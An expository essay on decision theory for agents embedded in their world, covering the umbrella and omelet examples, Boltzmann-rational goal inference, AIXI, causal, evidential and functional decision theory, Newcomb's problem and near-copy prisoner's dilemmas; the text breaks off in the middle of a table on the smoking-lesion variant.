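# Decision theory for agents inside the world they model, and what it means for inferring human goals

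## The basic terms of choosing actions and inferring goals

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is uncertain what each action will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. The standard theory places the agent outside the world, like a player who picks an input that the game turns into a result. Actual agents live inside the world they reason about. Their bodies and brains obey the same physics as everything around them, other people can predict them, and they might try to predict their own choices. Such agents are called *embedded agents*, and parts of the standard theory fail or need repair when applied to them.

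Goal inference is the reverse problem, in which an observer watches what an agent does and tries to work out what it wants. The two subjects are connected because an action is evidence about a goal only for someone who has an account of how goals lead to actions. If that account is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too.

### One choice, with numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the terms with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. The two actions are taking it and leaving it at home. The walker can't control whether it rains, and gives rain a probability of 0.6. The three possible outcomes are being dry but carrying an umbrella, being wet, and being dry with both hands free. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number that measures how strongly the walker prefers it to the others. When an agent makes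 a long series of choices, researchers often score each step instead and call the score a *reward*.

The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) · U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the outcomes, and Pₐ(o) is the probability of o if the agent does a. (Causal and evidential decision theory define this probability differently, but the definitions agree when the action and the state of the world are independent, as packing and rain are.) The Encyclopedia gives two utility functions for the same walk. The names in the table are added for convenience.

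| | Rain-averse goal | Rain-tolerant goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

For the rain-averse walker, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 from taking it, so this walker takes it. For the rain-tolerant walker, leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 from taking it, so this walker leaves it at home. Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order, so knowing someone's ranking is not enough to determine what they should do under uncertainty. The relative distances between the utilities also matter. Their absolute size does not, because doubling all the utilities, or adding seven to each, does not change which action is better.

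The walker's beliefs about the weather, and about what rain does to a person without an umbrella, make up a *world model*, a representation of how the world is and how it changes. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation. With the utilities above, the rain-averse walker's best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds one half. For the rain-tolerant walker, the threshold is two thirds. A forecast of 60 percent falls between the two thresholds, so this choice distinguishes the two goals. At 90 percent, both walkers would do best to take the umbrella, so an onlooker who saw one would learn much less about the walker's goal.

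All of this is the forward problem of deriving an action from a world model, a utility function and a *decision rule* (here, "choose the action with the highest expected utility").

### From the action back to the goal

Suppose an observer knows the forecast, sees the walker leave the house with an umbrella, and wants to know which goal the walker has. This is the inverse problem. People routinely solve versions of it, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled that skill as a Bayesian calculation in which the observer uses a model of how goals lead to plans to infer goals from actions. In machine learning, methods for this problem are called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high reward. The inverse version, which Stuart Russell defined in 1998,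 starts with measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, plus a model of its environment, and looks for the reward function that the agent is optimising.

A perfectly rational walker would make the umbrella case easy, since only the rain-averse goal recommends taking it. But suppose the walker takes the umbrella on Monday and leaves it on Tuesday, with the same forecast both days. Neither goal fits, and an observer who insists on perfect rationality has no candidate left. The usual remedy is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common language for many kinds of human feedback. In the notation of the umbrella example,

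P(a | U) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(b))

where the sum runs over every available action b. The number β stands for how rational the chooser is. At zero the choice is completely random, and as β grows without limit the chooser always picks the best action.

Take β = 1. A rain-averse walker then brings the umbrella with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or about 0.73. A rain-tolerant walker brings it with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^4.4), or about 0.40. *Bayes' rule* turns these figures into a verdict on the goal:

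P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) · P(goal) / P(action)

If the observer initially thought the two goals equally likely, the probability of the rain-averse goal after seeing the umbrella once is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.40), or about 65 percent. If the observer had initially given that goal a probability of 20 percent, it would have risen to only about 31 percent.

One umbrella is weak evidence, and more sightings strengthen it. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's policy stays the same over time, which lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. Five umbrellas on five days with the same forecast then raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 95 percent. For agents whose actions have later consequences, the exponent contains the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and acts optimally afterwards. Ramachandran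 and Amir also argue for reporting a probability distribution over reward functions, because behaviour usually fits several. In their small example, at least three quite different reward functions explain why an agent keeps returning to the same places.

The inference also depends on β, which the observer has to assume or estimate. Seeing the agent take an umbrella once raises the probability of the rain-averse goal to 89 percent if β = 5, but leaves it unchanged if β = 0.

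This formula has its roots in mathematical psychology, in R. Duncan Luce's axiom about choices among separate options. Jeon and colleagues offer a more recent justification. Of all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a given distance of the best, this one has maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond that constraint. That makes it a reasonable default for an observer who knows little about how someone goes wrong, but it is weaker as a description of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, including one, common in marketing research, in which people maximise a utility disturbed by random shocks.

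The formula also has a known flaw in that it treats duplicate options as separate choices. If the rain-averse walker gets a second, identical umbrella, the probability of taking one of them rises from 73 to 84 percent, although the walker has no new reason to take one. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect by asking people to pick a route across a grid. With one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5 percent went left. A separate group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there. Based on the first group's choices, the formula predicted that 23 percent of the second group would go left, but 41 percent did. The extra routes changed people's choices far less than the formula predicted, so an observer who trusted it would have overestimated how much people liked the left.

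### Why infer goals instead of copying behaviour

For a machine meant to serve human values, inferring people's goals has two advantages over copying their behaviour. The first is that goals can guide choices in new circumstances. A copy of the walker's behaviour at 60 percent doesn't specify what to do when a light raincoat is also available, whereas the walker's utility function, plus a number for wearing a raincoat, determines the choice. Ramachandran and Amir argue more generally that a reward function is usually the most transferable description of a task, because one can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. The second advantage, which Christiano describes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, is the possibility of improving on human decisions. Many uses of AI call for better decisions than the available human experts make, and a perfect model of human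 behaviour leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better, a machine has to know which parts of the behaviour serve the person's goals and which parts are mistakes.

That knowledge has to come from the forward model, so errors in the forward model become errors about goals. Suppose the walker is rain-tolerant but reads a better forecast than the observer, one that gives rain a 90 percent chance every day. With β = 1, this walker takes the umbrella on about eight days in ten. An observer who believes the walker is acting on a 60 percent chance, and who sees the umbrella on exactly eight days in ten, ends up 96 percent sure that the walker is rain-averse. An observer with the right forecast who sees the same ten days ends up 96 percent sure that the walker is rain-tolerant. More days of watching would only make the first observer more confident, and no amount of data of the same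 kind will correct the mistake. The first observer's inference is *misspecified*, meaning that it assumes a wrong account of how the walker's goals produce behaviour.

The account can also fail for reasons other than beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, describe a person who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. An algorithm that doesn't model forgetting might conclude that the person likes resetting passwords. They also note that an observer who thinks someone had an option they never had may infer that they wanted to avoid it. An observer who doesn't know that a walker's umbrella is broken, for example, may conclude that the walker doesn't mind rain. And people are often still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a viewer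 who tries a range of film genres before settling on thrillers. They stress that noisy rationality alone does not cover this case, because it describes a failure to optimise and does not describe learning.

Developers use the same formula to train today's language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of model outputs, and developers fit a reward function to their choices, normally with one fixed β for everybody. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats every error as random noise, while many human errors lean the same way. Their example is an experiment in which most people judged that a politically active woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Such errors do not cancel out across many annotators, so they end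 up in the learned reward. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspect ones. On two datasets built to provoke biased answers, the models they trained this way preferred the unbiased answer more often. The method needs a judge that can already recognise a biased choice, so it improves the forward model by adding outside knowledge of human error.

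### Alexei and Emmy

An observer could in principle add mistaken beliefs, faulty memory and bias to the umbrella calculation one at a time. A deeper assumption in that calculation is that the walker is separate from the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pictures, and choosing well means finding the input with the best output. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

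Emmy is in her world. Which action she takes is one more fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have turned out worse. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic"; another name is *separate agents*. Their formal model of one is AIXI, an idealised learner too powerful for any computer to run. Agents like Emmy differ from it in four ways:

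- They do not have well-defined input and output channels. If the walker's sister leaves a spare umbrella in the car whenever she expects the walker to forget one, the contents of the car depend on what sort of chooser the walker is, and not only on what the walker does this morning.
- They are smaller than their environment, so an exact model of the world will not fit inside them. Bayes' rule works by ruling out hypotheses, and such an agent may not be able to hold even one that is fully correct.
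- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves. Emmy may foresee her own choice before she has made it, and she may change the way she thinks, or even what she is after, without meaning to.
- They consist of parts similar to those of the environment. Those parts can break or work against one another, and nothing guarantees that the result looks like a single goal with some noise on top.

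Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four are closely connected. For instance, a world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes a related point about reinforcement learning. The usual single-agent theory assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, but a real environment may contain other agents running a similar policy.

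The people whose goals a machine would have to infer are all Emmys. Demski and Garrabrant list learning such an agent's goals, inconsistencies included, as an open problem in their field. The umbrella calculation treated the walker as an Alexei. This does little harm when only rain matters, since the weather does not depend on what anyone packs, but the calculation could give the wrong answer in the case of the sister with the spare umbrella.

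## When an agent can be treated as separate from its world

The standard theory of choice assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the chooser in any decision, as in the example of the umbrella and the rain. This assumption is often true or close to true, and it makes choices much easier to analyse, so it helps to see exactly where the theory relies on it.

### Savage's acts, states and outcomes

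The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its most widely used form in the 1950s. In his best-known example, as Richard Jeffrey tells it in *Savage's Omelet*, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that must be used in the omelet or wasted. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
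| Into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Thrown away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The columns are *states*, which describe whatever matters to the result but lies outside the cook's control. The cells are outcomes. An *act*, for Savage, is a whole row, or in mathematical terms a function f that gives an outcome f(s) for every state s. Its expected utility is

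EU(f) = Σ P(s) · U(f(s))

The probability P is not indexed by act, so the same beliefs about the states apply to every act. This is legitimate only if the choice of act has no influence on which state holds. The theory assumes this by treating the chooser as separate from the world.

Given this assumption, the cook can find out what would have happened under another act by reading a different row of the same column. An act that does better in every column is the better act, whatever the probabilities. Savage could also prove that anyone whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

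The table misleads when the act influences what its columns describe. *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977) mentions the choice between a plane and a car, where the act matters since someone who flies cannot have a car crash. Suppose a traveller takes "injured on the way" and "unhurt" as the states. With invented utilities that make flying 10 units worse than driving in each state, the table looks like this.

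| | Injured on the way | Unhurt |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | −900 | 100 |
| Fly | −910 | 90 |

Driving is better by 10 in both columns, so it comes out ahead whatever probability the traveller gives to an injury. By the same reasoning, drivers should never wear an uncomfortable seat belt. The reasoning fails because it ignores that flying makes an injury less likely. If driving carries a 3 percent risk of injury and flying practically none, a better table has states that describe the road, which the traveller's choice doesn't affect.

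| | Reckless driver on the route (3%) | Clear road (97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | −900 | 100 |
| Fly | 90 | 90 |

Driving is now worth 0.03 × (−900) + 0.97 × 100 = 70, and flying is worth 90.

The economist Peter Fishburn proposed a different repair, which keeps the outcomes of the first table and gives each act its own probabilities for them. The result is again 70 against 90. Spohn considered this the most natural model of choice, although he saw little hope of recovering so many probabilities from a person's preferences. Fishburn also showed how to turn any such model back into a Savage table. Each state becomes a complete list of what would happen under every act, for instance "injured if I drive, unhurt if I fly". The traveller's choice does not alter the list, so the states are again independent of the act. But to fill in the list, a chooser must already know the counterfactuals that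 the table was supposed to provide, and Spohn thought it better to avoid such conditionals. Savage himself questioned whether it was even possible to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being".

### AIXI, a separate agent that learns

Savage's cook starts with a finished table. AIXI, the idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has to find out how its world responds. Demski and Garrabrant give its equation, which in a slightly adapted notation is

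aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over every program q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. It is easiest to read from right to left.

- T is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and each program q is one hypothesis about the world. It takes AIXI's actions a₁ to aₘ as input and prints what AIXI will observe (o) and the rewards it will receive (r). A program counts only if it reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far, followed by the particular future under consideration.
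- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simple worlds count for more.
- The square bracket is the total reward from the present step k to the final step m.
- The sums over o and r average across what AIXI might see next. The maxima between them stand for its later choices, and at each later step AIXI expects to take the best action open to it.
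- The arg max at the front returns the action with which the best plan begins.

Suppose AIXI looks one step ahead and only two programs fit its history. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right, and a 5-bit program does the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so left scores 0.125, right scores about 0.031, and AIXI goes left. If no reward arrives, the 3-bit program no longer fits the history, and AIXI goes right the next time.

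The programs AIXI uses to model its environment take its actions as inputs and don't model what produces them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. If an action would let someone rewire AIXI's circuits, AIXI can account for the possibility that its later actions will have no effect, because some of the programs ignore later inputs. But it can't account for a change in how it chooses, because its equation assumes it will pick the action with the highest expected reward at every later step.

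Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses would not work either. To weigh all the programs, AIXI has to determine what each will eventually print, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will print anything more. AIXI is therefore uncomputable, while its hypotheses are computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter use a somewhat wider class of environments, whose probabilities a program need only approximate from below, but AIXI is harder to compute than those too. AIXI's hypotheses therefore generally exclude any world that contains a working AIXI. Researchers have designed embedded variants that narrow this gap. The separation gives the original AIXI a strong guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant note that, under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment.

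### Jeffrey's acts as propositions

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who retold the omelet story, put the act back into the agent's model of the world. In the framework he published in 1965, acts, states and outcomes are all *propositions*, statements that can be true or false, and an agent has a probability and a utility for each. An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. Its value is the average value of the ways in which it might come true:

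U(A) = Σ U(A and o) · P(o | A)

Here P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome o given that A is true, which is P(A and o) divided by P(A). Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they will drive and a 1.2 percent chance that they will drive and be injured. The probability of injury given driving is then 0.012 / 0.4, or 3 percent, and driving is worth 70 as before. The traveller can use the outcomes "injured" and "unhurt" directly, without first finding states that the choice doesn't affect.

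This is a step towards an embedded agent, since the agent's own act is now one event among others in its world model, but it also raises three problems. P(o | A) measures how strongly an act indicates an outcome, which can differ from how strongly the act produces it, as in Newcomb's problem. Preferences also constrain an agent's beliefs and utilities less than they do in Savage's theory. And it is not obvious what the traveller's 40 percent could mean, since the traveller is about to decide whether to drive or fly.

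### Probabilities for one's own acts

Spohn argued that a decision model should contain no probabilities for acts the agent controls, and Isaac Levi came to the same view. If they are right, separating the agent from its world is necessary as well as convenient, because anyone who deliberates has to leave their own choice out of their forecast of the world. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions of this thesis. In the weak version, a deliberating agent never gives an option a probability of exactly 0 or 1, while in the strong version the agent gives its options no probabilities at all.

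The strong thesis rules out probabilities for some outcomes as well as for acts. Suppose the traveller thinks an injury is 1.2 percent likely overall, 3 percent likely given driving, and impossible given flying. The probability of driving must then be 0.012 / 0.03 = 0.4. So if the traveller can't have a probability for driving, they can't have one for being injured either. Rabinowicz points out that Jeffrey's approach could survive in a reduced form, because an agent might have probabilities for outcomes given each act but none for the acts themselves.

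One of Spohn's arguments assumes that a person's probability for something can be read from the odds at which they will bet on it. Suppose act B is better than act A by 4 units. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A, the gain of 5 makes A the better act, so the agent should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but gains only 2, so the agent should refuse it. Willingness to bet on A thus depends on the gain and not on the odds, so no betting rate can serve as the probability of A. Rabinowicz, who supplies these numbers, replies that betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it, and that an agent who doubts their own follow-through may refuse even the first bet. He grants that a bet on one's own act changes one's reasons for doing it, and so cannot measure how likely the act was beforehand. This is an objection to using bets to measure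 degrees of belief, and it leaves open whether the agent had a degree of belief about the act.

Levi considers the act and the bet together. Suppose a is worth 10 and b is worth 6, and a bet costs 5 and pays back 5 if the agent does a. Taking the bet and doing a is still worth 10, while refusing it and doing b is worth 6, so the agent loses nothing by paying as much for the bet as it pays back. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent must be certain of doing a. Levi also holds that an act is not a real option for someone who is certain they won't do it. Then a is the only option left, and principles of rational choice never rule anything out. To avoid that, he denies that the options have probabilities.

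Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle is willing to swerve and accelerate, but will not accelerate if there is any doubt that they will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that a person who controls the act cannot have such doubt, and that a person who considers the bet alone has stopped deliberating about the act. He also concedes that probabilities for one's own options need not be incoherent. His argument applies only if they are betting rates that help determine expected values, and he considers them useless otherwise.

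Levi's other premise, that certainty about an act removes the alternative, can be challenged more directly. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) distinguishes being certain of something from being unable to affect it. A person whose genetic condition gives them a 30 percent chance of a fatal illness may be uncertain whether they will get it, yet unable to affect whether they do. Someone else may trust a close friend's prediction that they will adopt a child while they are still working through the reasons and have not yet decided. They are certain they will adopt partly because they are certain how they will decide, and the adoption still depends on their decision. If Hieronymi is right, even the weak thesis is false, and Levi cannot infer from an agent's certainty about an act that the agent has no alternative.

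Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that the strong thesis would leave gaps in an agent's beliefs. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote his example in which you know a great deal about someone's coming choice, assign probabilities to the options, and then discover that the person is you. It would be strange if the probabilities vanished then. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board shows no usable time while its flaps are turning, and a detective who is still digesting new evidence has no settled view of the butler's guilt. They add that deliberation is special because it changes the question. A guest at breakfast who asks "Will I order toast?" ends up asking "Shall I order toast?", and answers by considering the merits of toast rather than evidence about their own habits. But Liu and Price allow that a phone in the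 guest's pocket could go on predicting the order, and that whether guest and phone together make up one agent is partly a matter of definition. This is a large concession for embedded agents, since one part of such an agent could easily forecast what another part will do.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) illustrates a different kind of limit on self-prediction with Bob, a man who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts to his face. No forecast that Bob sees can be accurate, including his own. This is a problem for definite forecasts shown to contrarians, so a traveller with no urge to defy predictions can still be 40 percent confident of driving.

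Spohn's simplest argument, and the most interesting for embedded agents, is that people choose the act whose results they like best, however probable that act is, so its probability is irrelevant to the choice. This is true for the traveller, because comparing 70 with 90 doesn't use the 40 percent. It fails in Death in Damascus, a story in which a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the man will go. If Death's predictions are right nine times in ten, and the man thinks himself 80 percent likely to choose Damascus, he should think it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent likely that Death is there. Aleppo now looks safer, so he begins to lean towards it, which makes it look more dangerous. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes Brian Skyrms's model of such deliberation, in which the agent treats the current probabilities of the acts as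 evidence about the state, recalculates the expected utilities, and continues until one act reaches probability 1 or the probabilities stop changing. In this case they can settle at 50 percent, where both cities look equally dangerous.

The probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts make no difference when the states of the world are independent of its choice, and Spohn's argument works for agents who are already separate from their world in this way. Levi responds to predictors by denying that cases like Newcomb's problem are proper decision problems. This keeps the theory simple, but people do have to make decisions while others are predicting them.

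### A check for separability

Savage required that the act not influence the state. But an embedded agent can also be connected to the state in ways that don't depend on its act, as the man in the story is connected to Death's whereabouts. So, as a cautious rule, it is safe to model an agent as separate from its world when nothing else in that world predicts it, copies it, alters it or shares parts with it.

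| Condition | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing predicts the agent | A walker packs for rain, and the weather takes no account of the walker | The walker counts on the sister's spare umbrella, which depends on her forecast of the walker |
| Nothing copies the agent | A gardener decides when to water a single garden | A trading program runs on a thousand accounts, and each copy treats the price as fixed while all of them sell |
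| Nothing alters the agent | A cook decides about the sixth egg and is the same cook afterwards | A party guest considers a third drink, planning to decide later whether to drive home |
| Nothing shares parts with the agent | A chess program chooses a move, and no move affects the computer it runs on | A program decides which computers in a building to switch off, and runs on one of them |

The rule is stricter than necessary. A friend who privately guesses what the walker will do is a predictor, but causes no problem unless something the walker cares about depends on the guess. Some failures are also easy to repair. The party guest can treat the later decision as an uncertain event and assign some probability to driving home after a third drink. Even Levi allows this, because his thesis covers only the choice the agent is making now. Copies are harder, because it is unclear whether an agent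 with an exact double controls one body or both.

The example of the sister's umbrella shows how large the error can be. The rain-averse walker has the same utilities as before (5 for dry with an umbrella, 0 for wet, 10 for dry with free hands) and faces the same 60 percent chance of rain. This walker has nearly always carried an umbrella, and has therefore found a spare in the car on only one morning in ten. In a Savage table that fixes the chance of a spare at 10 percent, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.6 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.3, less than the 5 for taking it. But if the walker were the kind of person who leaves it at home, and the sister knew this, the spare would always be there, and leaving the umbrella at home would be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

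An observer can make the corresponding mistake about the walker's goal. Suppose the observer doesn't know about the sister, uses noisy rationality with β = 1 and starts with even odds. After seeing the walker set out without an umbrella, the observer will conclude with 69 percent confidence that the walker doesn't much mind getting wet. But the walker may hate rain and be relying on the sister. Decision rules give different answers about whether it is rational to rely on her this morning, when the spare is either already in the car or not.

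## Choosing a rule for comparing actions

The walker whose sister may have left a spare umbrella in the car has to judge, for each option, how likely it is that the umbrella is there. Suppose the sister predicts the walker's choice correctly nine times in ten. Then she has usually left an umbrella on mornings when the walker sets out without one, and seldom on other mornings.

*Causal decision theory* rates an action by what it would bring about. Packing has no effect on what is already in the car, so the chance of a spare stays at the usual 10 percent. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth 0.6 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.3, less than the 5 for taking it. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by how good the agent should expect the world to be, given that it takes that action. Given that the walker leaves the umbrella, the chance of a spare is 90 percent, so leaving it is worth 0.6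 × 0.9 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.7. *Functional decision theory* considers what would happen if the walker's way of deciding produced a certain result everywhere anyone runs or predicts it. If the sister forecasts by working through the decision as the walker would, this rule also favours leaving the umbrella.

### One formula, three kinds of probability

All three rules pick the action with the highest expected utility, and they disagree only about which probabilities to use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out the first two with a hidden state s, which covers whatever the agent can't observe when it chooses, such as the contents of the car. If U(a, s) is the expected utility of doing a in state s, the formulas are

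Evidential: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Causal: EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

where the sums run over the possible states. The evidential formula is Jeffrey's, with the action serving as evidence about the state. The causal formula looks like Savage's, because it uses the probability each state had anyway, and it too needs states that the action does not influence. In David Lewis's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes, each state is therefore a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

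The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation gives another way to write the causal rule. The world model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The operation do(a) sets the action to a, deletes every arrow leading into the action, and recalculates only the action's direct and indirect effects. The action is then no longer evidence about its own causes.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) keeps Pearl's operation but applies it to a different variable in the agent's model, F, which represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure. In the graph, arrows run from F to the agent's action and to anything else that runs or predicts the procedure.

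Functional: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) · U(o)

The sum runs over outcomes o. Their analogy is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. If both calculators happen to be pink, though, repainting one would not change the other. The functional rule keeps correlations that come from doing the same calculation and drops coincidental ones like the shared color.

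When everything that correlates with an action does so because the action causes it, the three formulas agree.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the rules disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already forecast the choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

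| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If her accuracy is q, one box is better when

1,000,000q > 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q)

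which simplifies to q > 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common for that reason, since employers who judge whether a candidate is trustworthy, or parents who guess what a child intends, often do much better than chance.

A causal agent assigns some probability p to the million being in the box, and p is the same for both options because neither affects what the predictor did. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal agent does that however accurate the predictor is. A functional agent reasons that the prediction depends on the output of its own decision procedure. It therefore gets the same values as an evidential agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and takes one box.

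Philosophers have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 percent of respondents favoured both boxes and 21.3 percent favoured one. The main argument for one box is that people who take it usually leave with a million dollars. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who takes only the opaque box and finds it full has given up $1,000 for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can also accept that it would be rational to make oneself a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction, but still hold that taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd for a correct theory of choice to advise people to stop following it. They add that the predictor rewards agents for what they do, regardless of their reasons, so any agent could have had the million.

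However, an argument from average winnings gives only limited support to a decision theory. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) points out that for almost any two theories, there are cases in which one does better than the other on average. He also describes a series of choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

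Lewis noticed that the *prisoner's dilemma* becomes a Newcomb problem when the players think alike. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the other player is a near-copy of the agent, such as a program with the same code and a slightly different history. Whichever move the agent makes, the near-copy makes the same move with probability q.

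For a selfish evidential agent, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when 7q > 5, so the chance of a matching move must exceed 5/7, or about 71 percent. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because the temptation to defect is large compared with the gain from matching.

A causal agent that thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. It defects even against an exact duplicate, so two causal duplicates get 1 each, while two evidential duplicates get 3 each.

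For a functional agent, it matters why the other player's move matches its own. Suppose the other player runs the agent's own procedure with probability r, and otherwise tosses a coin. Cooperating is worth 3r + 1.5(1 − r) and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 3/7. At r = 3/7, the other player matches the agent's move with probability 3/7 + 1/2 × 4/7 = 5/7, the same threshold as before. But if the players tend to match only because the same weather put them in the same mood, a functional agent will ignore the correlation, while an evidential agent may still count it. Real near-copies fall somewhere between these two cases. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's "logical control" over other players should be complete for exact copies and drop sharply for approximate ones, but they leave open how that would work.

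Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, observes that causal agents will also cooperate if they care about each other. With these payoffs, a causal agent that values the other player's winnings more than two thirds as much as its own will cooperate whatever it expects the other player to do. Someone who sees only the cooperation therefore cannot tell whether it comes from the agent's decision rule or its goal.

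### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Evidential agents do well against predictors because they treat their actions as evidence about the world, but choosing an action because it is good evidence is sometimes pointless. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so the evidential formula counts against smoking, even though abstaining wouldn't lower anyone's risk of cancer.

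Because smoking does cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version of the smoking lesion problem with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Half of all people carry the parasite. Carriers pet a kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy people do so with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10.

| | Pet the kitten | Leave it alone |
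|---|---|---|
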